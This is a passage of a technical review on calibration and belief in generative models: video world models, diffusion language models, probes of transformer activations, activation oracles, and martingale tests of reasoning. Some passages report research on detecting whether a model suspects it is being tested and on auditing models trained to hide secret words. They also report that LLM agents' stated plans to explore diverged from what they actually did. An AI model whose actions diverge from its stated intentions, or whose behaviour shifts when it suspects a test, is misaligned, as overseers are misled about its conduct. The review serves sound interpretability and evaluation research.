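*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), a smaller test, reached a similar conclusion. It used six models to generate 32 videos of each of nine random events, and found significant miscalibration in most combinations of model and scene. In the dice scene, Veo 3.1's readable videos all ended with the same face. A fair die has no most probable face, so these videos are not even best guesses from the correct posterior. Estimating a probability by counting outcomes in a model's videos, as forecasters count ensemble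 members, can therefore give a badly wrong answer.

PAWBench scores only how each video ends, in simple scenes with a short list of outcomes, so it does not test whether the intermediate motion has the right distribution.

### A confidence for each patch of the picture

A robot that predicts the results of its own movements has no time to generate 50 videos, and it usually has no true probabilities to compare them with. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3, a method that instead assigns a confidence to every small part of a single generated video. C3 works on the compressed representation in which the model generates the video. This representation divides each frame into patches with several values each, and C3 estimates the probability that each value is accurate.

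A *probe*, a small network trained to read a quantity from another model's internal activations, produces these probabilities from the video model's second-to-last layer. A generated value is "accurate" if it lies within a chosen distance of the value in a real recording of the same action. In training, each value is labeled 1 if it is accurate and 0 if not, and a proper scoring rule (Brier or logarithmic) is used to score the probe's probabilities. One version of C3 uses a fixed distance, another sorts errors into ranges, and a third lets the user choose the distance. The software then displays the probabilities as a heat map over the video.

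Mei and colleagues measured calibration. They grouped the predictions by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often its values were accurate. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. On 83 test recordings from DROID, a varied collection of robot-arm tasks, the average gap was 0.07 and the largest was 0.17.

They then tested a model trained on Bridge, another robot dataset, on 50 recordings they made with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. The average gap was 0.10 and the largest was again 0.17. In the examples they show, the heat map marked objects that the model had invented or deformed. When the required distance was very small, C3 was underconfident, which is the safer error for a robot. At best, training with a proper scoring rule guarantees calibration only on data like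 the training data, so the good results in unfamiliar scenes are encouraging but might not hold elsewhere.

An average over all patches may also make the method look better than it is, because most generated patches had small errors and a tester mainly needs to know about the few around the gripper and the objects it touches. The correlation between confidence and error was weak: −0.37 on Bridge for the fixed-distance version, −0.17 for the adjustable one, and −0.15 on DROID. In a separate comparison, the spread among several generated videos had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, against −0.36 for C3. The signs differ because spread measures uncertainty and C3 measures confidence. Repeated generation was slightly more informative, but it takes much more computing time.

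If the ball in the earlier example is equally likely to roll either way, a well-calibrated heat map would give the sharp ball on the left a confidence of about 50%. The heat map would show uncertainty that the frame alone does not, but the viewer still would not see a ball on the right.

### Language models that revise a whole draft

Some language models also use diffusion. They start with every word of the answer hidden, predict all the words at once, keep a few of the predictions and hide the rest again. They repeat this until no word is hidden. Each step fills in all the hidden words, so a viewer can read a complete draft every time. Words can't be averaged, so the draft usually shows the most probable word in each position.

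Choosing each word separately can produce an impossible result, like the gray pixel. Suppose the answer is "New York" with probability 40%, "Los Angeles" with 35% and "Los Alamos" with 25%. The most probable first word is "Los", at 60%, and the most probable second word is "York", at 40%. The draft therefore reads "Los York", which is not one of the possible answers.

Drafts often contain the right answer early. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, tested LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, on grade-school math problems. The correct answer had appeared by the halfway point in 97% of cases when the model kept its predictions in random order, and in 24% when it kept the most confident predictions first. The second setup also wrote the text in blocks, in order, which probably delayed the answer.

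These percentages cover only runs that ended with the right answer, and they record when it first appeared, even if it later vanished for a while. They do not measure how often a halfway draft is right. The gap between the model's scores for its top two candidates is a better guide. Li and colleagues used this gap to decide when to stop early, and cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 with little loss of accuracy.

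The model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model on the same kind of problem, with answers of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) written in 64 steps. The final answer was right for 68.5% of problems, but the right answer appeared at some step for 80.5%, so it had appeared in 38% of the problems the model got wrong. In one case the draft gave the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but ended with 2.

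The 80.5% depends on hindsight, because a viewer who does not know the answer cannot tell which draft to keep. A vote that counted all the drafts equally scored 68.0%, slightly worse than the final draft. A vote that favored later drafts scored 70.1%, closing less than a seventh of the 12-percentage-point gap between the final draft and the 80.5%. With answers of 512 tokens, that gap shrank to about 2 points.

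How much the drafts change is still informative. Wang and colleagues found that answers which stayed stable from step to step were more often correct. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports that disturbing the process early changes the meaning of the text, while disturbing it later mainly changes the wording. An overseer therefore has more reason to check the result after a late change in the answer than after a late change in phrasing. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that even late in the process, the model's uncertainty helps predict whether its output will be correct, so a display could usefully show that uncertainty beside the draft.

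## Small transformers whose correct posterior can be computed

Nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for the next word of an ordinary document, because nobody knows the process that produced it. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining a small random machine that emits a long stream of symbols, then training a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) to predict each next symbol. Because they know the machine's rules, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct posterior after every symbol and compare it with the network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way.

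### The Mess3 experiment

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a machine called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each other letter with probability 0.075.

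The filter for this machine works like the one for the faulty machine, and a single formula covers both of its steps. If the row vector η lists the probabilities of the three states, the belief after a letter x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one given state to another and emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones. Starting from equal probabilities, a first A gives 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second A raises the 85% to 97%, while a B instead gives 36%, 59% and 5%.

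Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy, pushed toward that letter's corner. After two letters there are nine possible copies, after ten there are 59,049, and the points they contain form a fractal. This shape depends only on the machine, so Shai and colleagues could predict it before looking inside the network.

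Their four-layer transformer passed 64 numbers per letter from layer to layer. They fitted a *linear probe*, which estimates the probability of each state as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The estimates reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, so a typical error was two percentage points or less.

A probe that reads 64 activation values might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. A probe fitted to 20% of the transformer's inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the activations, the probe placed every point near the center of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design alone.

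### A posterior inside, a sample on the screen

The network never displays this posterior. After a first A, the correct probabilities for the next letter are 67% for A and 16% each for B and C. Text-generation software normally draws one letter from these probabilities, so the reader sees a B in 16% of runs, although the posterior gives state A a probability of 85%. If the software always picks the likeliest letter, the reader sees A, which is a best guess. The activations hold the same posterior whichever letter the software picks.

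The drawn letter then becomes part of the input, and the network treats it like any other evidence. A drawn B changes the posterior to 59% for state B, although nothing has happened outside the network. If the network predicts perfectly, its belief about which state produced the first A still averages 85% over the letters it might draw, so it passes the martingale test. The finished text is a committed sample, and as with a sharpening diffusion preview, the model can grow more certain about it without learning anything about the world.

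### Separating a belief from a prediction

Mess3 has a weakness as a test because the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can tell these two probabilities apart. The fractal might therefore show only the network's next-letter prediction, which its training rewards directly.

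Shai and colleagues also tested a process without this problem. It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is a 1 with probability one half whatever the first was, but the network must still track the first bit because the third depends on it.

The distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in how far apart the network placed them, while the distances between the next-bit predictions explained 31%. Compared with the fractal, this is better evidence that the network represents a belief about the hidden state.

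The probe succeeded only when it read all layers together, so a tester who checked them one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the belief was missing. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so even a probe's failure on every layer is weak evidence that the belief is missing.

### How attention builds the belief

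Bayes' rule updates a belief one letter at a time, but each layer of a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how transformers with one layer handle this on Mess3. Attention, the part of the network that moves information between positions, starts from the long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each letter so far:

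P(state) + Σ [P(state | that letter alone) − P(state)].

Each correction shrinks by a constant factor for every step back in time. If the machine moves to each of the other states with probability x, the factor is 1 − 3x.

This sum differs from the correct posterior because it treats every letter as if it were the only evidence. Suppose the machine stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits the matching letter with probability 0.6. After a long run of A's, the sum gives state A 93%, but Bayes' rule gives it 82%. Each new A was partly expected, so it should count for less. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, transforms the sums so that they nearly match the correct posterior. A probe placed between the two parts would therefore measure an intermediate result and could make the network look miscalibrated.

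The theory also predicts that a network with only one attention head (one set of attention weights) will fail when x is greater than one third. The factor is then negative, so a letter's influence changes sign with each step back. A single head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head represented these beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and that adding a second head solved the problem.

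### What counts as correct for a pretrained model

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) calls tasks with a known posterior "wind tunnels". In one, the network receives noisy outputs of a hidden linear rule, and the exact posterior is a Gaussian with a known formula. In another, it has to store pairs of symbols and recall the partner of a given symbol, which tests memory more than belief updating.

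The correct posterior is less clear for a pretrained language model, because no experimenter designed the text it learned from. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. Probes identified which of nine means the numbers came from with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last.

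These results do not show that the model tracks its uncertainty about the mean. After 100 numbers, a correct posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of about 10. Including this uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the prediction for the next number only from 100 to 100.5, so a model that used only a best guess of the mean would produce almost the same output.

Sarfati and colleagues also changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean moved quickly, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. They compared the model with an ideal observer who assumes that the distribution never changes. After those 300 numbers, this observer would predict a mean of 392 and a spread of 196. The model's answer was much closer to the truth but wrong by this observer's standard. An observer who allowed for sudden changes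 would also have moved quickly, so the comparison mainly shows which assumption the model's behavior fits.

Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models 20,000 letters at a time from 40 hidden-state machines, 30 of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs. But for a typical machine, Qwen3.5-9B predicted only about as well as a simple program that uses just the last three to five letters. In most cases, a readout trained on a middle layer predicted the next letter better than the model's own output. The readout had the advantage of training on the correct probabilities, but the result still suggests that these models contain information that their displayed predictions do not fully reflect.

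### Whether the model uses the belief

A successful probe shows that the activations contain a belief, but not that the network uses it to predict. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not directly tested whether the network uses it. Later researchers tested this by changing the encoded belief and observing the output.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on pairs of random machines that respond to each other. The networks stored their beliefs about the two machines in separate parts of the activations. The researchers replaced the belief about one machine with the belief from a different sequence, then compared the new prediction with what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching Bayes' rule. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions, which suggests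 that the network computes its output from the belief instead of recognizing memorized cases. But for some of the processes they tried, these edits did not steer the predictions effectively.

When Balcells and colleagues wrote the appropriate belief into the activations of pretrained models, predictions stayed about as accurate as before, while writing in an unrelated belief made them much worse. Together with Ehrlich and colleagues' result, this is good evidence that at least some models use the belief the probe finds.

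*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) tests ways of editing the belief encoded in a language model trained to imitate a Bayesian program that recommends flights. Replacing the encoded belief with a typical example of another belief changed the recommendations as intended, with a balanced accuracy (which weights rare and common outcomes equally) of 0.77. Adding a fixed direction to the activations reached at most 0.59, and doing so at the token where the model states its choice never beat chance.

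Sarfati and colleagues' results suggest one reason for such failures. In Llama-3.2, the activations for different means lie along a curve. Moving in a straight line from the activations for a mean of 300 toward those for 700 produced a predicted mean of 500, but with far too wide a spread. Following the curve kept the spread close to 100. An edit may therefore fail only because it pushed the activations into a region they never normally occupy. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports both how well a probe fits and how much editing the same part of the activations changes the output, and a tester needs both figures.

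### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only what its designer trained it to detect. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report that their oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of finding hidden facts about a model. But an oracle's answer is also generated text, so it can itself be a sample or a best guess.

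Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*, measured how far to trust activation oracles' answers. They used models trained to give hints about one of 20 secret words without saying it, and put 6,000 questions to each of four oracles. They compared several measures of confidence, including the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed and the confidence from 0 to 100 that the oracle stated when asked.

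| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from the 20 words | Calibration error of agreement | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.13 | 0.56 |

The stated confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement was much more informative. In one example with the secret word "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

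In most of its wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password". When it had to choose from the list, it picked the right word in a third to a half of these cases, so a vague answer does not mean that the activations lack the information. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list and has to rely on the less accurate free text.

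### Invented detail

*Natural language autoencoders* describe activations without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. The first model samples its words, so running it again on the same activation can give a different description.

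These descriptions can capture information the model uses. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked only about half the time.

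The details are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions either had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a judge who saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one case, the source gave a performer's real name, and the description correctly said the text was about a person's real name but made up several other names.

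Some of the unsupported claims may still be true of the model, since a description can include the model's prediction of the text that follows, which the source text does not contain. This does not explain the invented names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

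More training may not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues saw it rise when they trained their own versions on three models. The reward depends on whether the text helps the second model rebuild the activation, and a false detail on the right theme can help. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

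Because the reward is based on squared error, it also gives no credit for some informative descriptions. Suppose an activation may point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the description doesn't improve the best possible reconstruction. Lek and colleagues designed a reward that depends on the whole distribution of possible activations. This reward kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in invented detail.

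Anthropic used these descriptions to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. The researchers read the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They warn that flagging 20% of transcripts does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. The any-of-50 rule alone could badly distort the figure, because it would flag 39% of transcripts if each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake. The actual chance must have been much lower, since the rule flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions.

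Even without that rule, a mention in 20% of descriptions could mean that the model's belief is 20%, or that its belief is firm but the describing model usually omits it. Balcells and colleagues' setup could help separate the two. A tester could choose moments when a known machine makes one letter 80% likely to come next, confirm with a probe that the activations encode this probability, and count how often an activation oracle names that letter.

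## Language models revising stated probabilities as evidence and reasoning accumulate

Most people who use a language model cannot inspect its activations, so they judge what it believes from the probabilities it gives and the text it writes. Both change as new evidence arrives or as the model reasons further about evidence it already has. A tester can compare these revisions with those of a correct filter, or check them for the martingale property. Both results depend heavily on how the tester measures the beliefs.

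### Forgetting old evidence

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave language models sequences of 100 observations from a source that changed halfway through. In one task, a die favored one face for the first 50 rolls and a different face afterwards. In the other, numbers came from a normal distribution whose mean jumped from 2 to −2. Before each observation, they read the model's probabilities for the next outcome directly from its output. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

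They compared each model with a *discounted filter*, which weakens its old belief before every update. If p(θ) is the belief about an unknown quantity θ, such as the die's bias, the filter replaces it with a distribution proportional to

p(θ)^γ

and then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. A forgetting factor γ of 1 means perfect memory. At 0.9, each observation loses a tenth of its remaining weight at every step, so the belief rests on roughly the last ten observations.

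Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time for 50 flips and 20% of the time after that. In a typical run, 25 flips after the change, a filter with perfect memory still puts the probability of heads at about 60%, while one with a γ of 0.9 puts it at about 29%. Before the change, though, the second filter's estimate varies more because it averages over fewer flips.

For each model and task, Zhang and colleagues chose the γ whose filter best matched the model's predictions over all 100 steps. The best γ was below 1 in every case, and the instruction-tuned models discounted earlier evidence faster than the base models.

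They then split the prediction error into two parts: the distance between the model and its best-fitting filter, and the distance between that filter and the true probabilities. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total, so they conclude that the models update in a principled way. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because any filter that learns from past observations is far from the truth just after a sudden change. The total is then large whatever the model does, and 13% of it can still be a substantial gap.

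A fitted γ below 1 does not show that the models depart from Bayes' rule, and neither does Llama-3.2's quick adjustment to a new mean in Sarfati and colleagues' test. Perfect memory is correct only if the source never changes, and even the exact filter for the faulty machine discounts old evidence at every predict step. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* shows how slowly a learner with perfect memory adapts. After v successes and u failures, it needs v − u + 1 more failures in a row before it considers failure more likely, so after 40 heads and 10 tails it needs 31 more tails. *Encoding surprise by retinal ganglion cells* cites earlier work in which a simple forgetful rule approximated exact Bayesian inference about a source that might change.

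A sequence without a change would be a better test, because forgetting old evidence is then an error if the observer knows that the source is fixed. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* reports this error in people, whose predictions of a random sequence with fixed probabilities kept shifting toward recent outcomes. The paper proposes that people let old evidence fade because precise beliefs take mental resources to maintain, whereas a common explanation is that people wrongly assume the world is changing. A language model's forgetting could likewise come from an assumption about the source or from a limit on what it retains.

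### Shifts caused by the model's own output

Suppose a trial of a headache drug has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and a language model generates outcomes for the other 50. The generated outcomes add no information about the drug, so the model's prediction for a patient, averaged over many sets of them, should be the same as before it generated any.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this example to introduce an early martingale test of language models. They call a violation an "introspective hallucination", because the model's predictions shift in response to data it made up. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. After 50 observed yes-or-no outcomes, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures became more common when they generated 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model except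 GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

Some failures on long sequences may result from small errors accumulating. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the correct pattern at each step, 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs will contain at least one departure. Falck and colleagues make this argument themselves and kept most of their generated sequences short for that reason.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that models fail exact tests of this kind, but measures how much the failures worsen predictions. After 256 yes-or-no outcomes, the expected logarithmic penalty of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than that of an exact Bayesian predictor, and a 14-billion-parameter version came within 0.011 bits. (Mixing the models' predictions with 1% of a uniform distribution prevented infinite penalties.) For comparison,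 assigning 50% to a fair coin flip incurs a penalty of 1 bit. The excess was larger in a regression task, where the 7-billion-parameter model continued a list of number pairs. It was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. A model can therefore fail a martingale test and still predict the next observation well. The failure matters more to the drug company, which relies on a long run of generated patients.

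Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question many times, adding each answer to the input for the next. On a commonsense question, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities for the options drifted during about the first five answers and then settled. The early drift shrank when the researchers included a few *seed answers* in the prompt, which they had collected by asking the model the plain question separately. It shrank further when they fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

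A model's stated probability can settle on the wrong value. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and each time we draw a ball we return it with another of the same color. The share of red balls has the martingale property exactly and settles in every run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws largely decide where. A model that reads its own earlier answers could behave the same way, so one long run that ends at 90% is poor evidence that the model started with a 90% belief. Kim and colleagues avoid this mistake by averaging over many runs.

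Kim and colleagues also conclude that the martingale property is necessary for a Bayesian belief but does not guarantee a calibrated one. When Llama-3.1-8B answered a set of commonsense questions repeatedly without seeds, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 78% when it answered each question once, as normal. With five seed answers, accuracy returned to 78%, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. The error fell only after fine-tuning, to 0.07, compared with 0.11 for normal answers.

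### Beliefs that reinforce themselves during reasoning

Reasoning is also text that a model generates and then reads. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's reasoning pushes its belief further in the direction it already leaned, which they call *belief entrenchment*. Their score is the slope M in a regression over many questions and reasoning steps:

change in belief = M × belief before the change + constant + error.

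If the martingale property holds, M is zero, because the present belief does not predict the next change. A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, and a negative M means beliefs tend to move back toward the middle. M can also be zero when the property fails. For example, a model that raised every probability by 5 points at each step would score zero, because the constant absorbs the shift.

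He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Each was run with no system prompt, with a prompt to question its own view, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing view. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability for the proposition after every step.

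The score was positive in 51 of the 54 setups with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for contested opinions. Each score is the slope for a single step, so the effect can compound over several steps. With a slope of 0.10 centered on 50%, beliefs that start at 70% and 30% would on average reach 82% and 18% after five steps. With a slope of 0.04, they would reach about 74% and 26%.

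All three exceptions came from paper decisions under the prompt to argue only for the existing view. The researchers had expected this prompt to produce the most entrenchment, and in forecasting it did increase the score on average. The score may therefore be a less reliable measure of entrenchment for paper decisions.

He and colleagues also found that setups with larger absolute Martingale Scores tended to have worse Brier scores. In forecasting, a setup with a Martingale Score near zero had a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the penalty for always answering 50%, while a setup with a Martingale Score of 0.04 did worse than that. They say they did not demonstrate this link for paper decisions. Entrenchment alone is unlikely to explain a large loss of accuracy, since moving a calibrated 70% to 82% adds only 0.014 to the expected Brier score.

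*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a mechanism, hypothesis lock-in, that could produce entrenchment. The model draws a first guess and builds its reasoning on it, which makes it unlikely to write anything that contradicts the guess. The guess is then a sample the model has committed to, and whether the Martingale Score detects this depends on how the model draws the guess. Suppose a model's belief is 60% yes, and its reasoning always ends with 95% confidence in the first guess. If the model guesses "yes" 60% of the time, the average final belief in "yes" is 59%, so the test detects almost no problem even though every run ends far too confident. If the model always guesses "yes", the belief rises predictably from 60% to 95%, which the test can detect.

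He and colleagues ran most models at a *temperature* of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable next word almost every time. If two words had probabilities of 60% and 40%, the model would pick the likelier one 98% of the time. The models' scores may therefore partly reflect reasoning built on best guesses. Low temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash ran at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and all nine of its step-by-step scores were also positive.

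The judge is a more serious concern because it received all the reasoning steps at once and filled in a belief for each. Its instructions were to use only the steps up to that point, but the later steps could still have influenced its early figures. If they did, those figures would be slightly too high before a rise and slightly too low before a fall, which looks like entrenchment. For example, a perfectly rational reasoner would score 0.04, about the average in forecasting, if initial beliefs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, changes had a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's early figures already included a fifth of each change. Showing the judge only the text written so far would remove this problem.

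The judge also gave its own opinion of the proposition as an independent observer rather than estimating the model's opinion. The score therefore measures how a reader's belief changes while following the model's argument. This is useful for assessing a display, but a one-sided argument could shift the judge's opinion predictably even if the model's own belief stayed the same.

### Whether reasoning alone should move a belief

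The models in that study received no new evidence while they reasoned. An ideal Bayesian would already have drawn every conclusion from the evidence, so its belief would not change. But real reasoners have limited time and learn from their own calculations.

A probability can justifiably rise slowly or fall suddenly without any new outside evidence. For example, someone judging whether 8,051 is prime might reasonably start at about 40% after seeing that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. Each further divisor that fails raises the probability a little, and it exceeds 95% by the time only 83 and 89 are left to try. When 83 turns out to divide 8,051, the probability drops to zero.

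The martingale property still applies to such a reasoner, because anyone who expects a calculation to raise a probability should raise it now. A model's belief may move a lot during reasoning, but its current value should not predict which way it will move. The Martingale Score tests this fairly, provided that the proposition stays the same throughout.

Many displays show confidence in the model's current answer, which can change. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the probability that the final answer will be correct from the probability that a *forced answer* is correct, meaning the answer a model gives when a tester cuts off its reasoning and makes it reply. An exact forecast of the final answer's correctness has the martingale property, but the forced answer's accuracy can rise or fall predictably. If a model would get 40% of a set of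 problems right at the start and 80% after reasoning, calibrated confidence in its current answer should rise from 40% to 80% on average, and a tester would be wrong to call this entrenchment.

The two probabilities can also diverge suddenly. Zhou and colleagues selected 90 points in a small model's reasoning where its forced answer was correct, and at each one inserted a sentence saying there was an error and giving a wrong answer. Immediately afterwards, only 32% of forced answers were correct. When the model continued reasoning instead, it ended with the correct answer in 94% of cases, almost the same as without the insertion. An overseer who saw only the current answer would have concluded that the model had been misled, and might have stopped it before it could recover.

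### How noise makes a rational agent look overreactive

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, studied models that did receive new evidence. Five frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) searched for the best protein, molecule or set of reaction conditions. In one task, the models chose a base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature from 1,728 combinations. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a small batch of experiments and then received the results from a table of real measurements.

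A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and estimated the probability that each option, such as a particular ligand, belonged to the best combination. The best combination is fixed, so a rational agent's probabilities should have the martingale property. Akke and colleagues applied both the Martingale Score and the excess-movement test after dealing with a fault that affects both.

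Suppose an agent's belief stays at exactly 50% and the judge reads it with some random error. If the judge reads 60%, its next reading will be 50% on average, so the belief seems to fall back. After a reading of 40%, it seems to recover. A tester would wrongly conclude that the agent keeps overreacting and correcting itself.

In general, let the measured belief be b = β + ε, where β is the true belief and ε is an independent error with variance σ². If primes mark the next round, the measured change is

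b′ − b = (β′ − β) + ε′ − ε.

The error ε raises the measured belief b and lowers the measured change. For a rational agent, the covariance between the two is therefore −σ² instead of zero, and the slope is

M = −σ² / (variance of β + σ²).

If error makes up just 4% of the variance in the measured beliefs, a rational agent scores −0.04. In the movement test, the same error adds 2σ² to the measured movement at each step, as Augenblick and Rabin derived. It affects the measured uncertainty equally at the start and the end, so that effect cancels.

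To remove the bias from the slope, Akke and colleagues use the belief from one round earlier, b₋₁, in place of b as the predictor:

corrected M = Cov(b′ − b, b₋₁) / Cov(b, b₋₁).

The error in b₋₁ does not appear in b or b′, so it drops out of both covariances on average.

Two consecutive measured changes share one error, which raises one of them and lowers the other. A rational agent's true changes are uncorrelated, so the average product of consecutive measured changes is −σ². The correction for movement multiplies that average by −2 to estimate the 2σ² due to noise, then subtracts the estimate. An agent that overreacts also tends to reverse its changes, so the correction removes some real overreaction along with the noise.

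They checked both corrections over 300 simulated campaigns, using an agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, with artificial error added to its beliefs.

| Test | Value for a rational agent | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | 0 | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Excess movement | 0 | 0.024 | −0.001 |

Without the corrections, both tests would have classified a perfectly rational agent as overreacting. Akke and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.8 with first noticing the bias, during a search for bugs in their code, but the fix it proposed was not enough.

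After correction, the real models still overreacted. The slope was negative and the excess movement was positive at every round. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as in later rounds. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels, and when they completely disguised the task as a choice among items such as cars, trees and animals.

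The corrections assume that the judge's errors are independent from round to round. If errors partly carry over, for example because the judge misreads the same kind of argument in the same way, a rational agent's corrected slope would still be somewhat too negative, so these errors could account for part of the measured overreaction.

Another difficulty is that the judge read text the models had written to choose the next batch. A good experimenter may include an untested ligand in one batch to learn about it, then leave it out of the next. If the judge mistakes "worth trying now" for "probably the best", its probability for that ligand will rise and fall even if the model's belief doesn't change. Akke and colleagues also calculated beliefs directly from the models' choices and found the same overreaction, but this check has the same weakness. In 35% of batches, however, an option to which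 the judge gave the highest probability was not in the batch, so the judge was not simply copying the choices.

The models' written intentions were also a poor guide to how widely they searched. Exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning traces, but when the models worked without a statistical tool, a stronger stated intention to explore had little or no correlation with how much they explored in the next batch. They stayed close to combinations they had already tested. An overseer who trusted the text would have expected a much wider search than the models carried out.

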